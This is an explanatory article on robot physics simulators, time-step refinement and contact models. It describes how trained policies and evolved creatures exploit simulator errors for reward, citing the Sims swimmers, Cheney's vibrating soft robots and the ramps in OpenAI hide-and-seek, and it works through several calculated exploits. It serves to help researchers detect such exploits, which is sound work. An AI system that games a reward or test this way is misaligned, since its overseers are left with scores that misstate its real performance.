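# Simulator exploits that survive time-step refinement, and how training can select for them

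## Physics simulators, time steps and exploits

A physics simulator is a program that predicts how bodies move by solving the equations of motion numerically. Engineers use simulators to test machines before building them. Robotics researchers use them to train controllers by trial and error, since a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage. Such training needs days or years of simulation, or billions of calls to the simulator, according to *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023).

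A simulator advances in discrete jumps, and the simulated time each jump covers is the time step, written h. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, report time steps of 4 ms in RoboTwin and 2 ms in LIBERO and RoboCasa, all standard sets of simulated robot tasks. Each of the controller's actions spans tens of time steps.

Simulated motion always differs somewhat from real motion. A controller trained in simulation can learn to rely on the difference and then work only in simulation. A common precaution is to rerun the controller with smaller time steps and reject it if the result changes. Smaller steps reduce the error from computing motion in discrete steps, but they don't correct errors in the equations themselves.

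### One step of a physics engine

The physics engine is the part of the simulator that computes the motion. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, divide its work into three routines, which handle the motion of linked bodies without contact, the search for contacts, and the contact forces. A single step runs roughly like this:

1. The engine looks for contacts. For each pair of bodies that touch or nearly touch, it computes the closest points, the direction perpendicular to the surfaces (the normal) and the gap d, which is negative if the bodies overlap.
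2. It computes the velocity the bodies would reach if no contact pushed back: v_free = v + h·a, where a is the acceleration due to gravity, motors and other forces.
3. It solves for the contact forces f and corrects the velocity: v⁺ = v_free + h·M⁻¹Jᵀf. Here M is the inertia of the whole system, and J is a matrix that converts its velocities into velocities at the contact points.
4. It moves the bodies: q⁺ = q + h·v⁺, where q stands for their positions.

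The fourth line uses the new velocity, which makes the method semi-implicit Euler (also called symplectic Euler or Euler–Cromer). Using the old velocity would make it explicit Euler, the simplest method. This small change has a large effect on energy. MuJoCo is a physics engine popular in robot learning. The *Computation* chapter of its manual includes explicit Euler only for teaching purposes, and the engine does not offer it.

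In this scheme the engine checks for contacts only once per step. A body moving at 10 m/s covers 20 mm in a 2 ms step, so it can be on one side of a thin plate at one check and on the other side at the next. The *Numerical Methods Primer* for DART, another open-source engine, lists this "tunneling" among the consequences of too large a step, along with instability in stiff springs and contacts that feel sticky. Smaller steps help with all of these, but computing time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so people who need billions of them keep h as large as they dare.

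### Non-penetration and Coulomb friction

Rigid bodies may not overlap, and a contact force may only push them apart, and only where they touch. Beker and colleagues express these rules in discrete form using two quantities: the normal force f_n, and the gap d divided by the time step h plus the normal velocity at the end of the step. Neither quantity may be negative, and at least one must be zero.

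Suppose a 1 kg ball is 1 mm above the floor, falling at 1 m/s, and h is 2 ms. Without a contact force, the ball would end the step about 1 mm inside the floor. The rule limits the downward speed to d/h = 0.5 m/s, so the engine applies an upward force of about 260 N, and the ball lands exactly on the surface. A second push of the same size stops it during the next step. With h = 1 ms, the engine would do nearly all the stopping in one step, with a force of about 1,010 N. The total push is almost the same in both runs, but the peak force is about four times as large with the shorter step, even though the ball and floor are the same.

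Friction acts along the surface. Coulomb's law limits it to μ times the normal force, where μ is the friction coefficient of the two materials:

‖f_t‖ ≤ μ·f_n

The contact forces that satisfy this inequality, drawn as arrows from the contact point, fill a cone around the normal called the friction cone. The force can lie anywhere in the cone while the surfaces stick, but once they slide, it lies on the cone's boundary and friction points directly against the sliding. For a 1 kg block on a level floor with μ = 0.5, friction can reach 4.9 N. A sideways push of 3 N therefore leaves the block at rest, while a push of 6 N moves it with a net force of 1.1 N.

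Both laws are awkward to compute. Le Lidec and colleagues describe their graphs as infinitely steep, because the normal force can take any value from zero upwards when the gap is zero, and friction can take any value up to its limit when the sliding speed is zero. Most engines therefore soften one or both laws, for instance by treating the floor as a stiff spring. This softening is a source of error separate from the time step.

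### How training produces exploits

A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that chooses a simulated agent's actions from what the agent senses. At each decision, the designers' program assigns a number called the reward, and the sum of rewards over an episode is the return. In reinforcement learning, a program runs the policy many times, adjusts it to make actions that led to high reward more likely, and repeats. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the objective as a policy that maximizes long-term cumulative reward. Evolutionary algorithms have the same objective, but they score a population of candidates, copy the best with random changes, and score again.

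The optimizer receives only the simulated score. A policy can improve that score by getting better at the task or by steering into situations where the simulator's errors raise it, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish the two. An exploit is behaviour that scores well in simulation because of a simulator error and would score worse in reality.

Some odd results of training are not simulator exploits. In the early 1990s the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. He first selected them for average speed over the ground, and got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) retell the episode in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of 32 such stories. The simulated physics was correct, since a real tower also picks up speed as it topples. The fault was in what Sims had chosen to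 reward. A simulator error that loses the policy its reward is not an exploit either. In one episode that Zhou and colleagues examined, a policy placed a can correctly in a basket, but the engine registered an overlap that did not exist and the can shot out at 22 m/s, so the benchmark recorded a failure.

### Documented cases

Sims's creatures found real exploits when he selected them for swimming. His simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which was adequate for ordinary motion but accumulated errors when parts moved fast. According to Lehman and colleagues, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which gave them "free energy" and let them swim at unrealistic speeds. Lehman and colleagues blame the integration method and do not mention the step size, but the two are hard to separate because the error of an Euler method depends on the step size h. Sims's finished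 simulator used a more accurate method that estimated its own error and adapted the step accordingly.

In a later case from the same collection, the step size is explicitly identified as the cause. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots built from cells, in a simulator that used a rule of thumb to choose smaller time steps for robots with more cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, so the simulator used a large step. The lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps before the engine registered a collision. The engine pushed them out with a corrective force, which gave the robots the energy to vibrate across the floor. Cheney's group raised the minimum body size, added damping at the ground and changed the rule for the step. The case is unusual because the optimizer indirectly controlled the time step.

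Other exploits have no evident connection to the time step. When Sims selected for jumping, some creatures threw themselves into the air by knocking two of their own corners together in a particular way. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a bug in the collision code. It is not known whether a smaller time step would have suppressed the bug.

More recently, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. Dharna and colleagues describe two tricks the agents learned. Hiders pushed ramps into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, so that the ramps passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer use them. Seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelter. Baker's team attributed the ramp trick to MuJoCo's contact physics and did not mention the time step. A ramp could pass through a wall because the time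 step is too coarse or because the wall is too soft, so it remains unclear whether the time step was responsible.

The surfing is easier to judge. It worked because agents could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. That rule is part of the simulated world's equations and does not depend on the time step h, so an agent that can propel itself without pushing against anything at 2 ms can also do so at 0.02 ms.

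### An energy error that refinement removes

The kind of error that Sims's swimmers fed on is simple enough to work out by hand. Take a mass m on a spring without damping, with position x and velocity v, which oscillates at ω radians per second. Explicit Euler advances it by

x⁺ = x + h·v
v⁺ = v − h·ω²·x

The true energy, E = ½m(v² + ω²x²), is constant. If one puts the updated values into this formula, the cross terms cancel and what remains is

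E⁺ = (1 + ω²h²)·E

The energy grows at every step, regardless of the spring's state. IPPP's *Harmonic motion*, a lecture from Durham University, derives the same result for a pendulum.

A 1 kg mass on a spring of stiffness 10,000 N/m has an angular frequency ω of 100 rad/s. One oscillation takes 63 ms, so a 1 ms step seems fine enough. Suppose a policy is rewarded for how high it can throw the mass. It stretches the spring by 1 mm, storing 0.005 J, lets the mass oscillate for a second, and then converts all the energy into height.

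| Time step | Energy factor per step | Steps in one second | Energy after one second | Height reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 1.01 | 1,000 | about 21,000-fold | 10.7 m |
| 0.1 ms | 1.0001 | 10,000 | 2.7-fold | 1.4 mm |
| 0.01 ms | 1.000001 | 100,000 | 1.1-fold | 0.56 mm |
| exact solution | – | – | unchanged | 0.51 mm |

At a time step of 1 ms, an optimizer would very likely exploit this trembling. A policy that depends on it loses nearly all its reward as the time step h is refined, because the energy grows over a duration T by a factor of about exp(ω²hT), which goes to one as h goes to zero.

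Step sizes can be meaningfully compared only over the same length of simulated time. With explicit Euler, the spring's energy eventually grows without limit for any fixed h, however small, so IPPP calls the method unsuitable for long oscillations. The energy multiplies by roughly 20,000 in one second at a step of 1 ms, and in 100 seconds at 0.01 ms.

Semi-implicit Euler does not have this steady energy drift. On the same spring at 1 ms, the energy oscillates by about 5 per cent around a constant value, and the errors cancel over each oscillation. Modern engines therefore avoid the textbook error, but not every similar one. A fast-spinning body of uneven shape experiences gyroscopic forces, and MuJoCo's developers warn that integrating these explicitly can make the body gain energy until the simulation diverges.

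### The refinement check

The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, recommend a safeguard against policies that exploit numerical artifacts. One replays a sample of successful trajectories with a smaller time step, tighter solver tolerances or perturbed contact parameters, and discards any behaviour whose success does not survive. They advise doing this before generating a large dataset, because an unnoticed artifact ends up in thousands of training examples. The refinement check is the narrower test that changes the time step and nothing else:

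1. Freeze the policy. Keep the reward, the starting states, the random seeds and the simulated duration of each episode.
2. Keep the control rate. If the policy chose an action every 20 ms during training, it still does. At h = 2 ms each action lasts 10 physics steps, at 1 ms it lasts 20. Someone who leaves the count at 10 has doubled the robot's reaction speed and is testing a different task.
3. Keep every physical parameter (mass, friction coefficient, stiffness, damping) at the same value in physical units.
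4. Run the policy at the training step, then at a half, a quarter and an eighth of it, over many episodes each.
5. Compare the average returns. If the return falls away as h shrinks, the policy was living on the step size.

In a simulator like Cheney's, which sets its own step according to the robot's body, the tester has to override the rule first.

Step 4 can either replay the recorded actions or let the policy choose new ones from what it senses. Replay keeps the commands identical, so any difference in outcome comes from the physics. Zhou and colleagues use it to trace failures to particular engine settings, though they do not vary the time step. They always replay from the start of an episode, because in PhysX, the engine under RoboTwin, trajectories restarted from a saved state drift apart by millimetres to centimetres once bodies touch. Replayed commands cannot correct for small deviations,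 and a behaviour that exploits no simulator flaw but involves a lot of contact may fail for that reason alone. A policy that responds to what it senses can correct itself, as it would on a real robot, but then the runs no longer match action for action, and only averages over many episodes are comparable.

Halving the time step once is enough to expose the trembling spring, because the height drops from 10.7 m at 1 ms to about 7.5 cm at 0.5 ms. Smaller gains are harder to detect. A softer spring with ω = 10 rad/s gains 10 per cent in energy over one second at 1 ms and 5 per cent at 0.5 ms, and ordinary variation between episodes could easily hide this difference. The further halvings in step 4 and the large number of episodes are meant to catch such cases.

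## What a refinement check measures and what cancels out of it

If a policy's return stays the same through every halving of the time step h, what that shows depends on the model the simulator approaches as h goes to zero. This limit model is a set of continuous-time equations with particular values for the masses, stiffnesses and friction coefficients. It describes the real robot, but may do so incorrectly.

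### The argument

Write J_h for the average return of a fixed policy at time step h, J_0 for its return in the limit model, and J_real for its return on the real robot. The argument then runs:

1. As h shrinks and everything else stays fixed, J_h approaches a single value, J_0.
2. The gap between simulation and reality is therefore the sum of a discretization error, J_h − J_0, and the error of the limit model, J_0 − J_real:
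   J_h − J_real = (J_h − J_0) + (J_0 − J_real)
3. A refinement check compares J_h with J_{h/2}.
4. The error of the limit model does not contain h. It is the same in both runs, and the subtraction removes it:
   J_h − J_{h/2} = (J_h − J_0) − (J_{h/2} − J_0)
5. So the check measures a change in the discretization error and carries no information about the error of the limit model.

The limit model can be wrong because its equations misdescribe the robot (model-form error) or because its equations are right but use wrong parameter values (parameter error). An exploit that depends on either error is step-independent, meaning that its gain does not vanish as the time step shrinks.

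The conclusion follows algebraically from the assumptions that J_h approaches a single value and that everything else stays fixed. The second assumption can fail unnoticed, because some simulators tie other settings to the step. In *Torch-DPhys* (2026), a reactor simulation with step-dependent stabilization coefficients, an eightfold refinement changed the maximum core temperature by 0.8 K, and the runs converged to a common result only when those coefficients were held fixed.

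### A block on the wrong floor

Suppose a policy is rewarded for getting a block past a line 60 cm away, and the quickest way is to launch the block at 2 m/s and let it slide. The simulated floor has a friction coefficient of 0.3, and the real floor 0.5. A sliding block stops after v²/(2μg), which is 68.0 cm in the simulator as the time step h goes to zero and 40.8 cm in reality. At a finite time step, semi-implicit Euler falls short of the 68.0 cm by about v·h/2, because it moves the block in each step at the speed it has after friction has slowed it.

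| Time step | Simulated distance | Discretization error | Error of the limit model | Total gap to reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 65.96 cm | −2.00 cm | +27.18 cm | +25.18 cm |
| 10 ms | 66.96 cm | −1.00 cm | +27.18 cm | +26.18 cm |
| 5 ms | 67.46 cm | −0.50 cm | +27.18 cm | +26.68 cm |
| limit | 67.96 cm | 0 | +27.18 cm | +27.18 cm |

The block crosses the line at every step size, so the policy gets the same reward in every run and passes the check. On the real floor, the policy fails every time. Refinement makes the simulated distance slightly less accurate, because the two errors have opposite signs and partly cancel when the step is coarse.

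### Estimating the limit from two runs

Engineers have a standard way to get more out of such a table than "the result changed" or "it didn't". For small h, the discretization error usually shrinks like a power of h, so that J_h ≈ J_0 + C·h^p. The exponent p is the order of the method, which is 1 for the Euler methods. A run with a step r times as large gives J_rh ≈ J_0 + C·r^p·h^p. Eliminating C from the two equations leaves the formula for Richardson extrapolation:

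J_0 ≈ J_h + (J_h − J_rh) / (r^p − 1)

For the block's distance at time steps of 5 and 10 ms, with r = 2 and p = 1, this gives a limit of 67.46 + 0.50 = 67.96 cm without using any information about real friction.

The formula holds only if the steps are already small enough for the power law. Roy, in *Verification*, an encyclopedia entry on numerical accuracy, recommends testing this with a third run, from which one can compute the order actually observed:

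p ≈ ln[(J_{r²h} − J_rh) / (J_rh − J_h)] / ln r

The three distances in the table differ by 1.00 and 0.50 cm, so p = ln 2 / ln 2 = 1, as expected. Roy then multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor to get a band around the finest result. A factor of 1.5 would put the block's distance at 67.46 ± 0.75 cm. This band contains the limit but misses the real distance by 26 cm.

Refinement checks are harder to apply to robots than to sliding blocks. Roy calls the power-law range extremely difficult to reach in complex applications, and impacts add to the difficulty because they make velocities jump. Le Lidec and colleagues note that this lack of smoothness lowers the order of any method that steps through contacts. A pass-or-fail reward is even harder to check, since it stays constant over a range of step sizes and then jumps.

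Two coarse runs can also agree by accident. A body moving at 10 m/s can tunnel through a 3 mm plate with a time step of either 2 ms or 1 ms. At 0.25 ms it moves only 2.5 mm per step and can no longer skip the plate. So agreement between two runs is weak evidence even about discretization error, the only error the comparison addresses.

### Verification and validation

Engineers who simulate aircraft or reactors have long treated the two kinds of error separately, as problems of verification and validation. Roache (1998), following Boehm and Blottner, defines verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". Roy's *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* treats verification as a matter of mathematics and validation as a matter of physics. Validation needs measurements of the real system, because nothing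 inside the simulation can replace them.

Roy further divides verification into solution verification and code verification. Solution verification, which includes the refinement check, estimates the numerical error of a particular run. Code verification looks for programming mistakes, which a refinement check can miss. If a programmer has typed a wrong sign into the friction routine, the simulator may still converge smoothly, but to the solution of the wrong equations. The limit model is then the one the code converges to, even if the manual describes a different one.

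Roy's remedy is the method of manufactured solutions. The tester picks a smooth solution in advance, works out which source terms would make it exact, adds them to the equations, and checks that the program approaches the chosen solution at the expected rate. Because this known answer is mathematical rather than physical, a program could pass with a friction coefficient of either 0.3 or 0.5.

Robot simulators developed outside this tradition. According to *CENIC* (Kurtz and Castro, 2025), most use fixed-step methods from computer graphics and games, where speed matters more than accuracy, while engineering tools in aerospace and the car industry developed alongside formal procedures for verification and validation.

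### Three sources of error in contact simulation

Le Lidec and colleagues list three things that can make a contact simulation inaccurate: the solver may compute the contact forces imprecisely, the contact model may be wrong, and the simulation advances in discrete time steps. To separate these sources of error, they reimplemented the contact methods of several engines on one code base, so that differences in collision detection or joint handling would not affect the comparison. They measured how long each solver took to reach a given accuracy. They then let the solvers run practically without limit and recorded how far the forces still violated the contact laws, which isolates the error due to the contact model. They also varied the solver's stopping tolerance and the time step separately.

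The time-step test is a refinement check. It drags a cube across a plane with a steadily growing force and compares each method at various time steps with the same method at 0.01 ms. RaiSim, an engine for legged robots, was among the least sensitive, and its energy curve barely changed with the step. Yet in another test, with a cube sliding to rest, the RaiSim method dissipated less energy than the exact solution because its friction does not always point directly against the sliding. The formula for that deviation does not contain the time step. These results illustrate the cancellation well, although they come from different tests.

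The three sources do not divide cleanly between the two terms of the decomposition. For example, one contact model in the comparison lets a sliding cube hover at a height proportional to h, so refinement removes that modeling fault.

Solver error can also confound a refinement check. In one test, Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube, and the methods that treat contacts one at a time ran out of iterations before finding the right forces. Many engines limit the iterations per step, so halving the step also doubles the number of iterations per simulated second. A change in return may therefore come as much from more accurate forces as from the smaller step. The tester can avoid this by setting a tight solver tolerance in all runs. Roy's rule of thumb is that solver error should be at least 100 times smaller than the discretization error.

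How much the contact model matters depends on the task. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot walking under the same controller with different contact models, all with a 1 ms time step. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the walking speeds were nearly identical. On bumpy ground with a coefficient of 0.3, where the feet slip, the speeds differed significantly. Some of that difference might shrink at smaller steps, as hovering does, so the experiment does not show how far apart the models would remain as the step approaches zero.

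### Adapting the step to a chosen accuracy

The refinement check has a stronger relative that runs inside the simulation. In error-controlled integration, the user chooses an accuracy instead of a time step. CENIC, Kurtz and Castro's integrator for robots in contact, works like this:

1. It advances the simulation by one full step, and separately by two half steps from the same starting state.
2. It takes the largest difference between the two resulting sets of positions as the error estimate e.
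3. If e is within the tolerance ε, it keeps the result of the two half steps and moves on. Otherwise it discards both.
4. In either case it computes a new step from h_new = h·(ε/e)^(1/2), apart from a safety margin and some limits on how fast the step may change.

An error four times the tolerance halves the step. The integrator takes tiny steps during a collision and long ones while objects lie still, and every step has passed its own small refinement check. A brief numerical error that would hardly change the average return still triggers a smaller step.

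Kurtz and Castro compared fixed time steps with error control on a task with thin objects and stiff controllers. A remotely operated robot dropped a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a bin and emptied the bin onto a wire dish rack, and they replayed the recorded motion in simulation. With fixed steps of 20, 10 and 2 ms, objects rattled or passed through each other. These visible faults disappeared only at 1 ms, when the simulation ran at 21 per cent of real time. They also disappeared with error control at a tolerance of 10⁻³, and the simulation then ran at 342 per cent of real time.

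This is the best case for refinement, and Kurtz and Castro state its limit explicitly. They write that error control "decouples numerical error from modeling error" and that the engineer must still choose the contact model and parameters. They dropped 20 objects into a bin at contact stiffnesses from 10² to 10¹⁶ N/m (steel is around 10⁷ N/m), always with the same tolerance, and CENIC completed every run. At most one of those stiffnesses can be right for a given pair of objects, and the error estimate does not indicate which.

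CENIC also has numerical limits. Its tolerance applies to each step, so errors can still accumulate over an episode. It measures the error in positions only, because velocities change so abruptly on impact that including them would force very small steps. Thin objects can also pass through each other, although a tighter tolerance usually prevents this.

### When the limit is missing or ambiguous

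The argument assumed that J_h approaches a single value. For perfectly rigid bodies with Coulomb friction, this can be false. The classic example, from the French mathematician Paul Painlevé, is a rod whose lower tip slides along the floor. The tip's upward acceleration is

a = b + p·f_n

where b is the acceleration it would have without contact, f_n is the normal force, and p says how strongly that force accelerates the tip. Normally p is positive, so pushing the tip up moves it up. But friction grows with the normal force and can turn the rod so that the tip digs in. For a uniform rod of mass m at an angle θ to the floor,

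p = (1 + 3cos²θ − 3μ·sinθ·cosθ) / m

A 1 kg rod at 63° with μ = 2 has p = −0.8, so each newton of upward push accelerates the tip downwards by 0.8 m/s². If b is −2 m/s², the tip accelerates into the floor without a contact force, and any upward push from the floor increases that acceleration, so the equations have no solution. If b is +2 m/s², the tip can either lift off with no contact force or stay on the floor under a force of 2.5 N, and both motions satisfy the equations.

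Champneys and Várkonyi (2016), in *The Painlevé paradox in contact mechanics*, regard the paradox as a failure of rigid-body theory rather than a puzzle about the real world. For a uniform rod, it requires a friction coefficient above 4/3, which is higher than most materials have. They warn against dismissing the paradox for that reason, because the threshold falls towards zero as the rod's mass concentrates at its centre. They connect the mechanism to chalk that skips when pushed across a blackboard and to robot arms that judder.

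The usual remedy is to put a spring, often with a damper, at the contact point, as in *On the regularization of impact without collision* (2016). Champneys and Várkonyi find that making this spring stiffer and stiffer resolves most single-contact cases, with exceptions that a moving body can reach in finite time. Cases with several contacts are harder. *Dynamics of mechanical systems with multiple sliding contacts* (2016) tests which of the possible motions are stable, and more than one of them can be stable.

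The assumption is therefore safer for engines with soft contact. MuJoCo's developers define their model in continuous time, so the simulation has a definite limit to approach as the time step shrinks, though the floor is still soft in that limit. They say that the continuous-time limit of rigid models is rarely investigated, and that with several simultaneous contacts it can depend on how the limit is taken.

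The outcome of an impact can be ambiguous even without unusual friction. *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous Frictional Impact* (Halm and Posa, 2021) describes a phone that falls flat and hits the ground with two corners at once. It may come to rest, but if one corner lands a moment earlier, the phone may instead tip onto the other. Coming to rest, tipping left and tipping right are all physically reasonable, and simulators commonly choose among them with a built-in rule.

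If the simulated phone is exactly level, both corners touch down in the same step at any step size h and the rule gives the same outcome, so a policy that relies on the phone coming to rest passes the check. If one corner is 0.1 mm lower and the phone falls at 1 m/s, the impacts are 0.1 ms apart. A 2 ms step will usually treat them as simultaneous, but a 0.01 ms step will separate them, and the outcome may change. Halm and Posa warn that learning in a simulator may inadvertently produce plans for such an ambiguous outcome.

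The argument still holds if we count the engine's rule as part of the limit model and the runs converge. The rule is then the same in both runs and cancels with the rest of that model, so the check cannot test the rule either. If the runs do not converge, J_0 does not exist and the decomposition has no meaning.

### Chaotic motion

Many systems have a limit as the time step shrinks but still give different trajectories at every practical time step, because small differences grow exponentially. If a difference grows by a factor of e every 0.1 seconds, one micrometre becomes a centimetre in less than a second. A billiards break and a bin of cutlery both behave this way. Kurtz and Castro's simulated dish rack did not match the real one object for object, even after the visible numerical faults had gone. They attributed this to chaotic dynamics, the model's sensitivity and the robot replaying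 its commands without correcting them.

A changed trajectory therefore doesn't prove that there is an exploit. A policy may drop the spoon in one run but not the other, yet succeed equally often at both step sizes. Comparing average returns avoids this false alarm, provided the averages converge even though single trajectories don't.

If a policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time, 100 episodes at each step size give a standard error of about 5.7 percentage points in the difference between the two success rates. With 1,600 episodes at each step size, the standard error is 1.4 points. Richardson extrapolation amplifies the noise. For r = 2 and p = 1, it computes 2J_h − J_2h, which has √5 (about 2.2) times the standard error of a single average. A tester should therefore report the smallest change the check could have detected.

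### Gradients that stay wrong

The division into two terms fails in one case even though the motion converges. Some training methods differentiate the simulator itself, applying the chain rule through every time step to calculate how a small change in the policy would change the return. Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion via Differentiable Simulation* that with hard contact, smaller steps make the motion more accurate but do not improve this gradient.

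*Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a toy example. A point mass starts at height q₀, moves down at 1 m/s without gravity, and bounces off the floor without losing speed. At time T, after the bounce, its height is T − q₀. Starting 1 mm higher means finishing 1 mm lower, so the gradient is −1.

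Now let the simulator take N steps of length h, and reverse the velocity at the first check that finds the mass at or below the floor, after k steps. The final height is

q₀ − k·h + (N − k)·h = q₀ + (N − 2k)·h

This differs from the exact height by less than 2h, so the motion converges. But a tiny change in q₀ almost never changes k. The chain rule treats k as a constant and returns a gradient of +1. k increases by one only when q₀ crosses a multiple of h, and the final height then drops by 2h. Plotted against q₀, the final height is a sawtooth that falls overall, though each tooth rises with slope +1. Smaller steps shrink the teeth but don't change their slope.

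A refinement check on this gradient would give +1 at both 2 ms and 0.02 ms, and the gradient would pass. But the limit model's gradient is −1. The error therefore comes from discretization and does not shrink with the time step, so agreement between runs does not show that it is small.

The exception affects training more than testing. A finished policy's return can still converge, and checking it works as before, but a wrong gradient can lead training to a different policy. When Schwarke and colleagues used these gradients to train a simulated four-legged robot with hard contact, the robot placed its feet in unreasonable patterns and sometimes failed. With the same hard contact, it learned a stable gait through ordinary reinforcement learning, which only compares returns. If the random variations in ordinary reinforcement learning are much larger than the teeth, its gradient estimate follows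 the overall slope.

When contact is modeled as a spring, the force builds up over several steps, and refinement does reduce the gradient error. Paulus and colleagues added adaptive time steps to a version of MuJoCo and cut the error for a bouncing cube by several orders of magnitude with the same amount of computation.

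## Contact stiffness: floors and objects modelled as springs

A contact model that treats the floor as a spring is known as compliant or penalty contact. It lets bodies overlap slightly and computes the contact force from the overlap:

1. The engine measures the overlap depth δ, which is the gap d with its sign reversed. If δ is negative, the bodies are apart and the force is zero.
2. It computes a spring force k·δ, where k is the stiffness in newtons per metre.
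3. It adds a damping force c·δ̇, where δ̇ is the speed at which the overlap grows. This takes energy out of the bounce.
4. If the sum is negative, it sets the force to zero, because a floor cannot pull.

For a body of mass m resting on a floor, these steps converge as h goes to zero to the equation

m·δ̈ = m·g − k·δ − c·δ̇

which holds while the body touches the floor. It contains the stiffness k but not the time step h, so a wrong stiffness is an error of the limit model.

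Take a 1 kg body on a contact of stiffness 10,000 N/m. It comes to rest where the spring carries its weight, at δ = m·g/k = 0.98 mm. If something disturbs it slightly and there is no damping, it oscillates like the mass in the explicit Euler example, at ω = √(k/m) = 100 rad/s with a period of about 63 ms. Semi-implicit Euler gets the resting depth exactly right at any stable step, because the forces balance at the same depth whatever h is. It gives a period of π·h/arcsin(ωh/2), which converges quickly:

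| Time step | Resting depth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.981 mm | 60.00 ms |
| 2 ms | 0.981 mm | 62.73 ms |
| 1 ms | 0.981 mm | 62.81 ms |
| 0.1 ms | 0.981 mm | 62.83 ms |
| limit | 0.981 mm | 62.83 ms |
| limit, with k = 10⁷ N/m | 0.001 mm | 1.99 ms |

The last row uses roughly the stiffness of steel. If the real floor is that stiff, the simulated period is wrong by about 61 ms, and refining the step from 1 ms to the limit changes the period by 0.03 ms.

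### Two calculated gains

Suppose a motor above the body can pull it up or push it down with at most 2 N, about a fifth of its weight, and a policy earns reward for getting the body off the floor. On a perfectly rigid floor, the motor is too weak to do this. On the springy floor, without damping, the policy can pull up for 30 ms, push down for 30 ms and pull up again. Each reversal adds to the oscillation, and the body leaves the floor after about 86 ms. This happens both at a time step of 1 ms and as the time step approaches zero, so the policy passes a refinement check.

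This works only if the contact is lightly damped and not too stiff. Damping is usually expressed as the damping ratio c/(2√(k·m)), and at a ratio of 1 the body settles without overshooting. The trick already fails above about 0.13, because the contact then absorbs energy as fast as a 2 N motor can add it. On the steel-like floor, the policy would have to reverse its push every millisecond, which a controller that acts every 10 ms cannot do.

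The second gain comes from pressing a part through a gap that is too tight for it. If the same body is 52 mm wide and the slot below it is 50 mm wide, the body rests on both rims, each with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m. Engines commonly push overlapping bodies apart along the shortest way out, which is upwards at first. Once the body has sunk more than 1 mm into the rims, the shortest way out is sideways, and only friction holds the body up. Sinking that far takes 10 N per rim, or 20 N in total. The body's weight supplies about 9.8 N, so a robot arm pressing slowly has to add only about 10.2 N. Inside the slot, each wall presses on the body with 10 N. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the two walls can support only 6 N in total, so the body drops through. At a stiffness of 10⁷ N/m, the arm would need to press with about 20,000 N.

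Both examples are calculations, not observed exploits. The forces in the second example depend only on the overlap, the stiffness and the friction coefficient, so a smaller time step would not change them.

### MuJoCo's soft contacts

MuJoCo does not normally ask its users for a stiffness in newtons per metre. MuJoCo's *Modeling*, the chapter of its manual on building models, describes three settings instead:

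- The time constant T sets how quickly the contact tries to undo an overlap. The default is 20 ms, and a larger value makes the contact softer.
- The damping ratio ζ is 1 by default, and smaller values make contacts bouncy.
- The impedance, written z here, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly the contact can resist. By default it rises from 0.9 to 0.95 over the first millimetre of overlap.

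The engine uses T and ζ to define a virtual spring and damper, which give the acceleration a_ref that would correct the overlap. It then mixes this with a_free, the acceleration the body would have without contact:

a = (1 − z)·a_free + z·a_ref

With an impedance of 0.9, a tenth of gravity's pull therefore always gets through, and the body sinks until the virtual spring makes up for it. For a constant impedance the resting depth is

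δ = (1 − z)·g·T²·ζ²

At the default time constant, the formula gives 0.39 mm for z = 0.9 and 0.20 mm for z = 0.95. A time constant of about 32 ms with z = 0.9 reproduces the example's 0.98 mm. The formula does not contain the time step h, although MuJoCo by default overrides time constants shorter than 2h.

The formula also omits mass, so on a single point contact a 1 kg ball and a 100 kg ball sink equally far, as if the floor had a stiffness of 25,000 N/m under the first and 2.5 million N/m under the second. On a real floor, the heavier ball would sink further. When a simulated robot picks up a load, the floor under it therefore becomes stiffer, and this error remains as the time step approaches zero.

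Le Lidec and colleagues see no physical justification for how MuJoCo sets compliance, the inverse of stiffness. Compliance should be a property of the materials in contact, but MuJoCo sets it to a small fraction of a quantity that describes how easily the contact points can be accelerated, which depends on the masses of the bodies. They regard this compliance as a numerical aid that makes the equations easier to solve and their solution unique.

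MuJoCo also assumes that every object has regained its shape before the next contact, a simplification its developers point out. If a finger pushes into a real soft material, pulls back faster than the material can recover and pushes again, the second push meets a dent. A policy that taps a soft object rapidly would therefore meet more resistance in simulation than in reality, at any time step.

### A quadruped on increasingly soft contacts

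Le Lidec and colleagues simulated Solo-12, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, standing on the floor while an external force pushed it horizontally. When they varied the compliance of its foot contacts, the normal forces changed linearly with the compliance, as they would with a spring.

The effect on friction was more serious. When the compliance also applied along the surface, as it does in MuJoCo, dry friction no longer held the feet still, and they oscillated sideways. The softening did help by removing spurious forces that pushed the feet against each other without moving the robot.

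The test varied the compliance, not the time step, so it does not directly show that the sideways motion survives refinement. The motion should survive in MuJoCo, since the softening is part of the continuous-time equations.

### Documented exploits of softness and overlap

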